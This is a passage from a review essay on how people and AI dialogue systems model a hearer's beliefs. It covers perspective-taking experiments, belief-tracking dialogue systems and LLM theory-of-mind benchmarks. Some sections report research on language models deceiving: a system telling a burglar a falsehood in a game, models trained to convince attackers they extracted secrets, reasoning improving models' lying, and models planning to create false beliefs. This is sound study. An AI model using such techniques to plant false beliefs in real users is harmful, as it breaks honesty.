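where β is the mental cost of taking the other's perspective. Expected accuracy depends on the weight that the partner is likely to use. At β = 0.1, the best weights in their simulation were 0.33 for the speaker and 0.55 for the hearer, so some neglect of the other's view was the efficient choice. The curtain experiment doesn't confirm this part of the model, because the weight that best fitted the speakers' descriptions was close to 1. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy for the cost to matter.

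In the candle study and a similar 2003 study by Keysar and colleagues, the director was a research assistant reading from a script. Hawkins and colleagues provide better evidence in their second experiment, which reran the 2003 study online with 116 pairs. Some speakers had to send the original wording, such as "the tape" for a cassette when the hearer could also see a roll of sticky tape hidden from the speaker. Others could write their own messages. Hearers moved the hidden object in 51% of the critical trials with scripted messages but in only 20% with unscripted ones.

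Independent judges found that the scripted descriptions fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, while the free descriptions fitted the intended object much better. Hearers may therefore have expected more help at first than the script gave them. They also adapted, since errors across both conditions fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hearers probably go wrong less often in ordinary conversation than in the scripted studies. But an error rate of one in five is still high, because a hearer who always took the speaker's view into account would have made almost no errors in either condition.

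Speakers are also too confident that hearers will understand them. Weizsäcker (2023), in *Misunderstandings*, describes an experiment in which people said ambiguous phrases such as "What a nice pen" and tried to convey one of four meanings by tone of voice. Speakers expected strangers to understand slightly more than five phrases in ten, but the strangers understood slightly fewer than four. Speakers expected their spouses to understand more than six, but the spouses understood about four. Knowing the hearer well made speakers' predictions less accurate because it raised their confidence but hardly improved the hearer's understanding.

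People who are hiding something make the same error. In another study that Weizsäcker describes, people tasted five drinks, one of them foul, and tried not to show which one it was. They predicted that 36% of observers would identify the foul drink, but only 20% did, the rate expected from guessing.

### Choosing a believable lie

Oey, Schachner and Vul, in *Designing good deception*, built a game to measure how people choose their lies and how they detect other people's. The speaker draws ten marbles from a box of red and blue ones and reports how many are red. The hearer sees the mix in the box but not the draw, and either accepts the report or calls it a lie. If the speaker reports k red marbles, the scores are:

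| Report | Hearer accepts | Hearer calls it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| True | speaker k, hearer 10 − k | speaker k, hearer −k |
| False | speaker k, hearer 10 − k | speaker −k, hearer k |

The players' goal was to win by as many points as possible. Suppose a speaker draws two red marbles from a box that is half red. An honest report that the hearer accepts leaves the speaker six points behind. Reporting five ties the score if the hearer accepts it and leaves the speaker ten points behind if the hearer challenges it. Reporting ten puts the speaker ten points ahead if accepted and twenty behind if challenged. If the hearer would challenge a report of five half the time and a report of ten 90% of the time, reporting five leaves the speaker five points behind on average, which is slightly better than telling the truth, while reporting ten leaves the speaker seventeen behind.

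Oey and colleagues compared three kinds of player: one with no model of its opponent, one that knew exactly how its opponent behaved, and one that worked out what a rational opponent would do, given that the opponent was doing the same. Without a model of its opponent, a liar ignores how suspicious its lies look, and a hearer calls out any unlikely number, including a report of one red marble, which nobody would gain by making up.

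In the first experiment, 193 students played 40 rounds against a computer program. They tended to exaggerate when they drew few red marbles and mostly told the truth when they drew about five or more. As hearers, they were more suspicious of higher reported numbers. Both patterns fit the players that model their opponents.

This is good evidence that people consider the other player's incentives, but weaker evidence that they nest beliefs. A hearer can become suspicious of high numbers from knowing only that the speaker scores points for red marbles. The model that was given its opponent's habits also made much the same predictions as the one that derived them, so the students could have learned those habits from experience. Oey and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 71 students got no feedback between rounds and the share of red marbles varied. They conclude that, overall,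 the models with a rational opponent describe people better than the one without.

### What the liar expects the hearer to believe

In *Attempting to detect a lie*, Jawer, Nielsen and Weizsäcker (2024) asked people directly about their second-order beliefs in an experiment with 251 participants. The speaker knew which of two payoff tables, A or B, applied and either told the hearer the truth about it or lied. The hearer then chose A or B, earning €12 for matching the true table and €4 otherwise. The speaker got €12 only if the hearer chose wrongly, and both players knew this.

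A hearer who thinks this through should expect a lie, and do the opposite of what the speaker says, if she believes that he expects her to trust him. She should expect the truth if she believes that he expects distrust. Trusting the message should therefore correlate negatively with believing that the speaker expects trust, but the observed correlation was positive, at about 0.2.

The hearers understood the game itself, since their choices closely matched their beliefs about whether the message was true. But they missed that speakers who expected to be trusted lied far more often than other speakers. This may be because hearers who were inclined to trust the message assumed the speaker could tell they were.

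Two-thirds of the speakers told the truth, even though they could gain only by deceiving, so a hearer who believed every message would have won two games out of three. The results come from people playing for the first time. After they swapped roles and played again, the inconsistency almost disappeared, with a correlation of 0.05. The students in the marble game, by contrast, had 20 rounds in each role to improve.

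### Doubts about the other person's ability

Hearers interpret the same words differently depending on how well they think the speaker reasons, even when nobody has a reason to lie. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025), in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, showed people a set of objects that included a red square and a red triangle, along with the message "red". The speaker could have sent "triangle" but had no message for "square", so a speaker who considered the hearer would have used "red" only for the square. Participants who were told that the speaker was an adult were much more likely to choose the square than those told it was a four-year-old, who were more likely to treat the message as ambiguous.

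Mayn and colleagues model this with a weight λ, the hearer's probability that the speaker chooses the best message instead of any true one. A speaker who means the square always says "red". One who means the triangle says it with probability (1 − λ)/2, because a careless speaker picks between two true messages at random. If both objects are equally likely beforehand, the hearer's belief in the square is

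1 / (1 + (1 − λ)/2) = 2 / (3 − λ)

This probability is 1 when the hearer is sure that the speaker is strategic, 0.8 when λ is one half, and two-thirds when the hearer is sure that the speaker is not strategic. Hearers who take words literally would split their belief evenly between the objects, which is below the model's minimum of two-thirds. Individuals varied a great deal.

Hearers rely less on the exact words of a foreign-accented speaker, but speakers choose their words more carefully for children and language learners. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) explains these seemingly opposite responses to doubts about a partner's ability with one model of the partner. The model has three parameters: what this kind of person is likely to say, how reliably their words and meanings correspond (fidelity), and how knowledgeable they are.

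How a hearer should interpret "the mother gave the candle the daughter" depends on the speaker's fidelity. Suppose the hearer thinks beforehand that it is 99% likely that the daughter got the candle, rather than the candle getting the daughter. If the speaker drops a "to" 0.5% of the time, the hearer should give the sensible meaning a probability of only 33%. If the speaker drops it 5% of the time, the probability rises to 83%. In an experiment by Gibson and colleagues (2017), people did choose the sensible meaning more often when the speaker had a foreign accent.

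A speaker's extra effort helps more when fidelity is low. Suppose a longer description increases the chance of being understood from 95% to 99% with a fluent hearer, and from 60% to 90% with a learner. A speaker who thinks the extra words are justified only by a gain of at least ten percentage points will use them only for the learner.

Discounting a speaker's words can itself cause misunderstandings. In a study by Lev-Ari (2015), reviewed by Wu and Cai, hearers who had been clicking on pictures of imaginary characters heard "click the ferry", and in their dialect "ferry" sounds like "fairy". They were more likely to click wrongly on a mermaid if the speaker was non-native and had made mistakes earlier. But the same doubt can keep a speaker from seeming insincere. In a study by Fairchild and colleagues (2020), a speaker looked into a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not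 the pears. People were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability rather than unwillingness if the speaker was non-native.

People also adjusted to machines, reusing a computer's words more when a start-up screen presented it as a basic system than when it seemed advanced. Loy and Demberg (2023), cited by Mayn and colleagues, found that speakers made less allowance for a computer's perspective than for a person's, and least of all for a modern computer's. In an earlier study, speakers made more allowance for computers than for people, perhaps because people then thought less of machines' abilities. Wu and Cai's explanation fits these results, but their proposal that "competence" combines fidelity with knowledge is still a conjecture.

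### Tracking knowledge or tracking beliefs

In *Mindreading in Conversation*, Westra and Nagel argue that researchers have confused tracking what other people know and don't know, which is easy, with representing beliefs that conflict with one's own, which is hard. A speaker who thinks "she knows that the road is closed" needs only one picture of the world, with a note that the other person shares this part of it. A speaker who thinks "she believes that the road is open" has to keep a second picture that conflicts with the first, which Westra and Nagel call decoupling. In their view, ordinary cooperative conversation relies mostly on tracking knowledge, and people save decoupling for repairing misunderstandings, deceiving and arguing. For example, you normally accept what a colleague tells you about when tomorrow's meeting starts, but if she says 5 a.m., you start to wonder what she really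 believes.

"She knows" and "she believes" involve the same number of levels, but Westra and Nagel distinguish them by whether the content may conflict with the speaker's own view. Their point differs from Taylor and Carletta's claim that cooperative dialogue seldom needs deep nesting, which is about the number of levels. FIPA's acts differ in a way similar to Westra and Nagel's distinction. An agent can inform a hearer without attributing any belief to it, but can disconfirm something only if it thinks the hearer wrongly believes it or is leaning towards believing it.

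Several of the experiments support Westra and Nagel. Galati and Brennan's storytellers needed to track only whether the hearer knew the story, and the speakers facing curtains needed to track only that the hearer could see something they couldn't. The Berlin and Aarhus hearers had trouble with the kind of reasoning that Westra and Nagel consider hard. Most of these hearers also followed the message despite the speaker's obvious motive to lie, which suggests that trust is a strong default.

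The candle study is harder to reconcile with the view. The director didn't know the smallest candle was there but had no false belief about it, yet hearers reached for it in about a fifth of the trials. Keysar and Horton's speakers likewise only had to notice what the hearer couldn't see, and they failed under time pressure. Tracking knowledge may be easier than tracking false beliefs, but it still takes effort, especially when people have to set aside something in plain sight. The "red" message raises a different difficulty, because the hearer has to consider how the speaker expected it to be understood, even though the exchange is cooperative and nobody has a false belief.

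Westra and Nagel also seem to underestimate how often a cooperative speaker needs to think about false beliefs. They treat this as a skill for deception, but a speaker also needs it to avoid deceiving by accident. A warehouse agent that tracked only what the delivery agent knows would not repeat information the delivery agent already had. But it could still mention that trucks used River Road at eight, without realising that the delivery agent would wrongly conclude that the road was open.

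## Dialogue systems built with a model of the hearer

In a dialogue system that represents the hearer's beliefs, researchers can remove or scramble that part and measure how much worse the system does. This test, called an ablation, shows how much the model of the hearer was contributing, which can't be tested the same way in people because nobody can remove a person's model of the hearer.

### Picking the sentence this hearer will understand

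The simplest of these systems generate several sentences and use a hearer model to choose one, much as the RSA speaker does. Zhu, Neubig and Bisk (2021), in *Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind*, built one for a game in which the speaker describes a picture and the hearer has to pick it out of ten. The hearers were neural networks, each with a vocabulary of 5,000 words spread unevenly over ten languages, so one might have mostly German words and another mostly Greek. For each picture, the speaker produced fifty descriptions, five in each language. Its hearer model predicted how likely the hearer was to pick the right picture after each description, and adjusted those predictions based on the hearer's previous picks.

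| How the speaker chose its description | Hearer found the picture |
|---|---|
| No hearer model | 37.4% |
| Hearer model that stayed fixed | 42.8% |
| Hearer model that adapted to each hearer | 58.2% |
| The hearer's own network in place of a model | 91.2% |

The last row shows that a good description was nearly always available. The adaptive speaker often failed to choose one because it mispredicted the hearer's response. The fixed model added only about five points, so most of the benefit came from learning about the particular hearer.

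Adding a hearer model usually changes how a system selects sentences, and that change might help on its own. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Language Acquisition with Theory of Mind*, controlled for this in a similar picture game. Their speaker gave each candidate sentence u for target picture x the score

P_speaker(u) × P_listener(x | u)^w

where P_listener is the internal hearer model's probability of choosing the target. At w = 0, the hearer model is still there but has no effect on the choice. Among speakers trained on sets of similar pictures, accuracy was 81% for the original design, 83% at w = 0 and 88% at w = 1,000. The hearer model's predictions therefore account for about five of the seven points gained. Among speakers trained on easier sets, the figures were 81%, 85% and 88%, so more than half of the gain had nothing to do with predicting the hearer.

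### Writing down what each side believes

These hearer models predict a choice, whereas MindDial, presented in *Enhancing Common Ground Alignment and Negotiation through Theory of Mind Modeling* (Qiu, Liu et al., 2023), puts the hearer's beliefs into words. Its main test is a game called Mutual Friends, in which two agents each have a private list of friends, with details such as hobby and school, and have to find the one friend on both lists.

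Suppose Alice thinks the mutual friend is Joe Smith, and Bob has just asked about Joe Davis. MindDial produces Alice's reply in three steps:

1. It asks a language model who Alice believes the mutual friend is, with "unknown" for any detail she isn't sure of. The answer is Joe Smith.
2. It asks who Alice believes that Bob believes it is. The answer is Joe Davis.
3. It puts both answers into a prompt and requests a reply that will bring them into line, such as "No, Smith."

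The first answer is a first-order belief and the second is a second-order belief, and for once a paper's labels match the count that includes the speaker's own belief. Qiu and colleagues then left out one answer or both:

| Beliefs in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.7% | 75.0% | 36.3% |
| Speaker's own belief | 18.3% | 75.0% | 42.0% |
| Estimate of the hearer's belief | 12.3% | 69.7% | 39.3% |
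| Both | 24.3% | 76.0% | 44.7% |

GPT-3.5 gains nearly 14 points from the top row to the bottom one, but more than half of that gain appears when the system writes down the speaker's own belief, before it models the hearer. Estimating the hearer's belief adds another six points for GPT-3.5, just under three for Llama and one for GPT-4. Even over all 900 games in the test set, chance would often produce a one-point difference.

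GPT-4 performed worse when it was given only the estimate of the hearer's belief. Perhaps such a prompt pulls the reply towards that belief, though the experiment does not test this. Poor estimates also hurt performance. GPT-4 identified the hearer's belief with a precision of 76%, but the smaller Llama 2 model reached only 30%, and it succeeded less often when given its own estimates of beliefs than when given none.

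MindDial was also tested on CaSiNo, a negotiation in which two campers divide three units each of food, water and firewood. With both beliefs in the prompt, two GPT-4 negotiators scored a combined 35.0 points, up from 33.7. The share of deals that could not be improved for one side without hurting the other rose from 8% to 20%. GPT-3.5 negotiators also gained, but did slightly better with either belief alone than with both.

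Sixteen students then played against GPT-3.5 with and without the added beliefs. They found the mutual friend in 62.5% of games with the beliefs and 57.1% without, a difference of a game or two with so few players. But they enjoyed the games with the beliefs more, rating them 7.6 out of 10 instead of 5.3.

### Conditions on what to mention

MindDial gives the language model its estimate of the hearer's beliefs and leaves it to decide what to do with them. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, add a rule for choosing which facts to use. Let P_S(E) be the speaker's probability that E is true, K_H E the statement that the hearer knows E, and ε a small margin for doubt. BEDA defines two kinds of act:

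- **Adversarial:** P_S(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_S(¬K_H E) ≥ 1 − ε
- **Alignment:** P_S(E) ≥ 1 − ε and P_S(K_H E) ≥ 1 − ε

In both adversarial and alignment acts, the speaker is confident that E is true. The speaker is also confident that the hearer doesn't know E in an adversarial act, and that the hearer knows E in an alignment act.

The word "adversarial" is misleading. By this definition, the warehouse agent performs an adversarial act when it tells the delivery agent about a closure the delivery agent hasn't heard of, and so does a teacher who tells students something new. The condition is nearly the same as FIPA's condition for informing. It is stricter in one way, because FIPA lets a speaker inform a hearer whose beliefs the speaker knows nothing about. It is broader in another, because it also covers a hearer who wrongly believes the opposite of E, a case FIPA reserves for disconfirming.

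Li and colleagues explain that the acts are named for their purposes, since facts the hearer doesn't know can serve misdirection, while shared facts build trust. But the definitions leave out purpose and describe the hearer only before the utterance. An honest adviser and a con artist could therefore choose the same fact under the same condition and differ only in what they expect the hearer to conclude from it.

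The system starts with a supplied list of facts that may matter in the game. A small trained classifier reads the dialogue and estimates which of them the hearer knows. The system then selects the facts that meet the condition for the chosen act. A language model writes the next message with those facts in its prompt, but the system doesn't check the message against the facts.

As a result, requiring E to be true does not prevent lying. In one game, a painting was in a plastic pouch and the speaker had to keep a burglar away from it. The system correctly selected the fact that the painting was in the pouch, though it also mistakenly listed the burglar's own look inside the pouch among the things the burglar didn't know. The language model then told the burglar that the painting was in the other container, but the burglar opened the pouch anyway.

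### What random beliefs show

BEDA tests adversarial acts with the Conditional Keeper-Burglar Game. A valuable object is in one of two containers, and the keeper succeeds if the burglar picks the other one. Each player knows some of the background, such as who opened which container and whether one of them made a noise. BEDA tests alignment acts with Mutual Friends. In CaSiNo, the system combines a preference that both sides know about with one that only the speaker knows.

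Li and colleagues compared BEDA with the same language models given no beliefs, and with a version that received random ones. These are some of the success rates:

| Game and language model | No beliefs | Random beliefs | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper-Burglar, GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Keeper-Burglar, Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Mutual Friends, GPT-4 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
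| Mutual Friends, GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Mutual Friends, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 15.9% | 31.9% |

Without the added beliefs, GPT-4.1-nano's keeper did little better than chance, since a burglar who chose a container at random would be wrong half the time. Random beliefs raised its success by 6.6 points, which must come from something other than knowing what the burglar believes, such as having more facts to talk about. The remaining 14 points of the gain depend on choosing the right facts. For GPT-4 in Mutual Friends, random beliefs made no difference, so the whole gain of 7.5 points depends on the content of the beliefs.

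For the smaller models, the random-belief control shows that the language model relied on the beliefs it received and performed much worse when they were false, but not that accurate beliefs helped much. With GPT-4o-mini, BEDA beat random beliefs by 37 points but beat no beliefs by less than two. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat random beliefs by 16 points but did slightly worse than no beliefs.

Li and colleagues also compare BEDA with MindDial, which reached 76.0% with GPT-4 in Mutual Friends, and conclude that estimating beliefs is not enough without a rule for using them. They may be right, but the systems also estimate beliefs differently. MindDial prompts a general-purpose model, while BEDA uses a classifier that was trained on about 68,000 labelled examples and was 90% accurate in this game. Some of BEDA's advantage may therefore come from better estimates. The reported figures also exclude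 outputs in the wrong format, so different games may have been left out for each method.

In CaSiNo, BEDA's deals were worth more on average than those of the other methods, although its classifier was only 74% accurate there.

Hearer models are also useful for deception in systems other than BEDA. In *Playing Along*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained language models to protect private information by convincing attackers that they had already extracted it. Across four attackers and six defence methods, improvements in modelling the attacker's beliefs went together with improvements in fooling it.

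### Deciding whether to say anything

Agents that share a task can also use a hearer model to decide when a message is worth sending. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, CoBel-World, and describe it in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*. Its agents move objects around a simulated house and record beliefs in a fixed notation, such as "Alice BELIEVE (Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom)". They call this a first-order belief, but it is second-order if Alice's own belief is counted as the first level.

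An agent updates its beliefs about the house from what it sees and hears, and its beliefs about its partner from the partner's messages. It then predicts what the partner will do next and checks whether only one of them has a relevant fact or whether their plans clash, such as when both are about to search the same room. If it finds either problem, it sends a message with the missing fact and its own intentions. Otherwise it continues its task without sending a message.

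With GPT-4o, the agents used about 900 message tokens (word fragments) per episode in a transport task, compared with about 2,500 for the rival system that used the fewest. They also completed slightly more of the task, 85% against 81%. Across tasks and language models, they cut messaging by 64% to 79%.

The ablation is less informative than these comparisons suggest. On a set of household tasks, the full system needed 52 steps. It needed 55 without the fixed notation and 68 without the module that updates and predicts beliefs. Two rival systems with no such module needed only about 60, so removing it evidently took away more than the hearer model. The module also predicted the state of the house and planned the agent's own moves. Wang and colleagues report only the number of steps for this test, not messages, so the evidence that belief modelling reduces the number of messages comes from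 comparing systems that differ in many other ways.

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) is a closer match because it compares one training method with and without a structured record of beliefs. Agents with the record did better on tasks in Minecraft, on the web and with software tools. The gains were largest where agents had to use each other's information but also track hidden facts and combine evidence from several sources, so it is again hard to tell how much the partner model contributed. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) addresses this by treating observing a partner, sharing knowledge with it and predicting its next action as separate factors.

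### When a person is wrong about the agent

A hearer can also have false beliefs about the speaker. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) built a learner that models what its human teacher thinks the learner knows, which requires third-order beliefs.

The teacher has a rule for sorting cards into two bins, for example that red cards go in the first, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. She places one card at a time, and the learner responds with a statement about what it has worked out. The session ends when she correctly decides that the learner knows the rule.

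Teachers tend to keep placing obvious examples, such as more red and blue cards, and to forget that the learner may still be considering rules about shape or number. The learner therefore keeps several models of the teacher, each with a different degree of this bias, and gives more weight to those that predict her moves. It uses the interactive POMDP framework to track these nested beliefs but not to plan ahead. If it detects a difference between what it knows and what she seems to think it knows, it tells her, "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape," and adds that another class is still possible.

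The learner also marks its confidence with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". As Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni explained in *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025), a bare "Reds belong in Pile 1" could make the teacher think the learner is certain when it is still considering other rules.

A learner might do better simply because it says more, so the two comparison learners sometimes made two ordinary statements. One did so whenever the teacher model would have triggered the extra feedback, and the other did so at random times. Thirty people taught all three learners. Callaghan and colleagues measured how informative each card was relative to the best card the teacher could have placed.

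Both the timing and the content of the feedback helped. After a single ordinary statement, teachers chose more informative cards for the learners that used the teacher model to time their feedback than for the one that timed it randomly. After two statements, teachers chose more informative cards for the learner that addressed their mistaken beliefs than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback more useful (3.6 compared with 3.1).

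Most other measures showed little effect. Teachers were no more confident in this learner, and many said that they couldn't tell the learners apart. More importantly, they placed about as many unnecessary cards after it had learned the rule, which is one of the most direct signs of a mistaken belief about what it knows. They tried to end the session too early less often, but this tendency was weak. The learner improved people's teaching without clearly improving their beliefs about it, much as the alert planner in the drone experiment improved people's responses but not their overall beliefs.

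### How far these results reach

An ablation shows how much a system depended on one of its parts, but not whether the task requires that part. DynoNet, a small 2017 network trained specifically for Mutual Friends, found the right friend 96% of the time, compared with 82% for people and 76% for GPT-4 with MindDial.

The effect of a hearer model is also hard to measure with Mutual Friends. The partner holds the other list, so the partner's beliefs about the mutual friend are evidence of who that friend is. Recording those beliefs also helps the language model keep track of which candidates remain, and Li and colleagues found that models without such a record sometimes kept proposing friends they had already ruled out. Better memory could account for some of the gains that these studies credit to modelling the hearer.

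The supplied lists of facts remove much of the difficulty. BEDA's classifier only has to decide whether a burglar knows each of a handful of facts, and it is trained on dialogues from the same game. A warehouse agent would first have to work out which facts to consider, out of the countless things the delivery agent might not know. Li and colleagues leave the problem of building such a list during the conversation to future work.

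The language models are old as well. In Mutual Friends, BEDA added 30 points to GPT-3.5 but 7.5 to GPT-4, and MindDial added 14 points to GPT-3.5 but one to GPT-4. Stronger models may already do what the added modules do, in which case the modules would contribute little to the models of late 2026. The Keeper-Burglar results fit this explanation less well, since Qwen2.5-14B started at 80% and still gained 12.5 points. Only new ablations on current models could settle whether the modules still help.

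A dialogue system can also have a high success rate while failing to keep track of who knows what. In *Resonant Minds* (2026), a study of conversational avatars, removing the partner model lowered all three reported scores. But a comparison mode called "script" achieved its conversational goals at a high rate while often using private information that the partner had never disclosed.

An agent may report a hearer's beliefs accurately just by reading the transcript they share. In the simulations of *Mind or Message?* (2026), agents' reports of what their partner believed about them matched the partner's own report 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The paper attributes this to both agents reading their answers off the shared transcript. That can work well in a closed game, where nearly everything the hearer learns about the speaker arrives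 in a message. It would fail for the warehouse agent as soon as the delivery agent read the county notice for itself and didn't mention it.

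## Tests of whether language models track and use a hearer's beliefs

A language model can be good at reporting what someone believes and still fail to use that information when choosing what to say. For example, a model might correctly answer that the delivery agent has heard about River Road, then tell the agent about it anyway. Most benchmarks measure only the ability to answer such questions. The model reads a story or transcript that it took no part in, then answers questions about the people in it. Fewer studies require the model to act on its answers.

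### Answering questions about beliefs

Many of these benchmarks rely on invented stories in which somebody leaves a room and misses something. *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) introduces COMMON-TOM, a benchmark based instead on four recorded phone calls, which the team had annotated turn by turn with what each person believed and what each took to be common ground. In one call, A asks whether B has given up smoking, and B answers no. That answer gives B a reason, which B lacked before, to think that A believes B still smokes. The benchmark contains 7,374 yes-or-no questions of this kind, each involving one, two or three beliefs.

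A June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 63.4% on a call held out for testing, where random answers scored 50.4%. A system called ReCoG, which first predicts each person's beliefs and then applies fixed rules to them, scored 71.0%. Two graduate students scored 80.0% on a sample of sixty questions. The comparison favours ReCoG, because Soubki and colleagues used the same rules to produce the answer key. The key may also contain debatable answers, since the students disagreed with a fifth of those in their sample.

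Accuracy can also hide inconsistent answers. Training a small Mistral model on the other three calls raised its accuracy only from about 61% to 64%, but it raised the share of propositions on which the model answered every question correctly from 20% to 61%.

People in real conversations are often unsure of what they think. Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, asked eight language models to estimate how strongly people held an opinion. They compared the estimates with ratings, which the participants themselves had given in two of the three collections of conversations. In one collection, strangers talked over video and then rated how much they liked each other and how much they thought the other person liked them. The models were scored by explained variance, which is 0% for a model that does no better than always guessing the average and 100% for a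 perfect one.

The models' raw estimates were far worse than guessing the average. After the researchers rescaled them using 100 labelled examples, the estimates explained an average of 0.5% of the variance in how much the strangers liked each other. Human guesses, rescaled the same way, explained only 2.7%, so the conversations may contain little evidence of liking. When the models had to estimate how much one stranger thought the other liked them, the best result was 1.8% of the variance.

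GPT-4o had the highest figure in the main comparison, 6.8%, on conversations about booking hotels and restaurants. Crowd workers had rated how satisfied the customer seemed in these conversations, so GPT-4o was predicting the opinions of other outside readers, which is probably easier than predicting the customer's own.

Both studies used only conversations between people, so they test what a model can infer from natural talk but not whether it tracks its own user's beliefs.

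### Newer models on nested beliefs

More recent scores, from October 2026, are available for the benchmark in which You and colleagues gave every layer of belief its own event. The table shows accuracy on questions about one or two characters' beliefs. The models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The direct scores cover stories and scripted dialogues, while the step-by-step scores cover only stories.

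| Model | One belief, direct | One belief, step by step | Two beliefs, direct | Two beliefs, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 94% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 93% | 33.0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 98% | 34.5% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 76% | 49.0% | 68% |

To work out what its hearer believes, a speaker needs the ability that one-belief questions test, and three of the four models do well on these if they reason first. To predict whether the hearer thinks it sincere, the speaker must also work out what the hearer believes about the speaker's own beliefs. On questions with this second layer, scores are only 58% to 68% even with step-by-step reasoning. People find these questions hard too. In a small pilot, people who could not reread the stories answered a third of the questions correctly, though the set included questions with up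 to five beliefs.

You et al. found that when two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answered two-belief questions incorrectly, they mostly gave the last-named person's own belief. Asked where the warehouse agent thinks the delivery agent thinks the truck is, a model making this error would say where the delivery agent thinks it is. When the researchers hid individual paragraphs from the models, these wrong answers usually depended most on the paragraph that established the last-named person's own belief, so the models had usually found relevant evidence, but for the wrong person's point of view.

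In the remedy proposed by You and colleagues, the model writes down who saw each event and who knew that they saw it, and an ordinary program works out the nested beliefs from this record. On questions that named five beliefs, this raised average accuracy from 35% with step-by-step reasoning to 81%. On questions that named two, the gain was much smaller, from 62% to 67%. On a subset of 90 questions, the program made no mistakes when given correct records, so the remaining errors there came from the records the models wrote.

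### Telling only those who need to be told

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, built a game in which the model must decide whether to speak. The model plays on a team and reads a description of people entering and leaving a room while others move objects between containers. It then learns, for example, that its teammate must name what is in the bag. A correct answer earns the team a point. Before the teammate answers, the model can tell someone what a container holds, ask someone what a container holds, or pass. Telling or asking carries a half-point penalty, but passing does not.

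If the model knows what is in the bag, the team's score depends on what the teammate believes:

| Teammate's belief about the bag | Score if the model passes | Score if the model tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.5 |

If both situations are equally common, a player that always tells and a player that never tells each average 0.5 points. A player that tells only when the teammate is wrong averages 0.75. The game therefore penalizes the redundant informing that Cohen and Perrault's planners were meant to avoid.

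Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. He then ran two further checks on models that had shown some success. In one, he replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, he kept the story but asked a question about somebody's knowledge or belief instead of requesting an action. These are the average scores without reasoning, where always giving the same response would get half of the actions right:

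| What the model has to distinguish | Right action from the story | Right action from the list | Right answer to a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the teammate knows or is out of date | 89.3% | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Whether the teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Whether the model itself knows or may be out of date | 53.2% | 91.9% | 61.5% |

The middle row has the widest gap between answering and acting. Models could nearly always say what a mistaken teammate believed, but chose the right action less than two-thirds of the time. Most of their errors were telling the teammate something it already believed. A crude rule of informing any teammate who has left the room could produce this result. That rule can succeed in the top row. In the middle row, the teammate may have left and still be right, because nobody moved the object or somebody put it back, and informing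 it then wastes half a point.

The gap may be slightly smaller than it looks, because the questions in that row were only about false beliefs, while many of the mistaken actions occurred when the teammate's belief was true. But the high scores with the list show that the models understood the rules and could apply them to beliefs already worked out for them. Their difficulty was in working out the beliefs and using them in one step.

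Reasoning before responding removed most of the problem. The best reasoning models were almost perfect at all the tasks, and they improved most at holding back unnecessary messages. Reasoning also made them better at lying to opponents. Ackerman's ten human players did well throughout, though he suspects they were more attentive than most people.

The bottom row tests whether a model that leaves the room while others stay behind suspects that its information is out of date and asks. Without reasoning, models hardly ever did better than chance at this, and newer models did no better than older ones. A dialogue agent with this weakness could model its hearer perfectly and still confidently assert outdated information. For example, a warehouse agent might report that River Road is closed without considering that the county may have reopened it since the morning.

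### Bringing about a belief

A speaker also has to predict what its hearer will believe after it speaks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of prediction without any talking. The model receives a goal, such as making Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it is somewhere else. It can move objects and direct people in and out of rooms, so it could let Olivia watch the clock go into the cupboard, send her out and then take the clock away. Harder goals concern what one person believes about another's belief, or combine several beliefs.

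GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. Its success rate varied more than theirs when the same tasks were given different settings, such as a hotel or a military base. The human participants used a click-and-drag display instead of text, and the researchers had screened out anyone who failed two simple tasks.

Each task also had a question-and-answer version, in which the model read a story where the goal was achieved and answered a question about each part of it. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it only had to answer. GPT-5 showed no clear difference. This fits Ackerman's results, in which the gap between knowledge and action was large for some models and small for the best ones.

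All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a positive sign for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. But it is weak reassurance, because the difference may reflect difficulty rather than any reluctance to deceive. Producing a false belief takes more work, since the planner has to control what the person doesn't see.

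### Understanding an utterance well enough to act

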